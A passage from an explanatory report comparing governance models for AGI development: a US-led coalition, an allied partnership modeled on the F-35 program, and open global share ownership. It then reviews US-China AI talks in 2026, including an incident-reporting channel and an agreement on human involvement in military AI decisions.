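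If the project worked as planned, it would create one dominant US-led coalition. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large intelligence explosion, the first AGI project might become a world government in practice. The paper favors a group of democracies over a single country because the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian.

China would probably see the project as American control, even if other countries had signed on. To stay in good standing, China would need permission from a body with an American majority before training any model above a set amount of compute. If it didn't comply, members would cut it off from AI-related trade. Countries that complied would get a share of the profits, access to some models and promises to respect their sovereignty. Forethought considers these reassurances important because outsiders might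 otherwise steal the model weights, neglect safety or attack. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up a rival satellite network, Intersputnik, so two blocs are at least as likely as one.

#### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a narrower partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modeled on the program that built the F-35 fighter. Allies would share the cost and provide chips, energy and researchers. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies could object or leave. The partnership would begin with one pilot model and gradually absorb other frontier projects by getting first claim on advanced chips.

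China would stay outside the partnership because of the risk of espionage. This plan also aims to create one leading bloc, and Belfield expects China to object to it as it objects to export controls. He still thinks China would fear it less than a purely American project. The US government could hardly keep plans for a surprise attack secret if it had to win over several allies first. The partnership would also have to tell its members when a training run would start and how much compute it would use, and it could pass some of that information to China.

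That reassurance would be weaker if the allies had no real power to stop the project. But if they were excluded, European and East Asian countries might try to build a joint project without the United States, which would add a third competitor. Belfield considers this a poor second choice for them, since several depend on American military protection.

#### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes keeping AGI development in companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom opposes nationalization partly because it would be unfair, since an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. Share ownership is unequal too, but Bostrom roughly estimates that it is distributed slightly less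 unequally across the world than ownership of a project shared equally among Americans alone would be.

A foreign government could buy up to perhaps 20% of a company. A host government could reserve shares with extra votes for countries that accept rules for responsible AI. To make seizure harder, companies could put data centers abroad or give several countries keys that, used together, could shut down the American data centers.

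The proposal could involve one company or many. The version with many companies is close to the present situation, while the version with one would concentrate development in a single company with owners around the world. Neither would end the rivalry between states. Bostrom thinks China might keep its own projects even if it owned American shares, because the United States could still refuse to export its best AI. The shares would only give Chinese leaders something to gain from American success, which might make them less eager to race the United States or sabotage its projects.

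China would have good reason to doubt that those shares would be honored, since a government that cut off foreign users of Fable 5 could also cut off foreign shareholders. Bostrom's legal protections would help most if other countries controlled enough of the data centers to enforce them, but the US government would be reluctant to allow that.

### US-China talks

The two governments have begun to discuss AI even though neither has nationalized its labs. The idea of a dialogue on frontier models came up at the presidential summit in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. The Cairo Review also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested the United States use its lead to build a global safety body that might include China. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs.

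The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, and it has not stopped the United States or China from expanding their arsenals. The START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, are a closer precedent for two national AI projects. Belfield suggests a similar treaty for AI as a possible next step.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. Both promised another exchange by the end of November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up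 AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

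None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. They are closer to the crisis management that The Cairo Review predicted than to arms control. The incident channel also depends on what the labs tell their governments, since officials can warn the other country only about accidents they know of. State ownership could help officials learn of accidents, but a government might be less willing to report one in its own military project than one at a private company.
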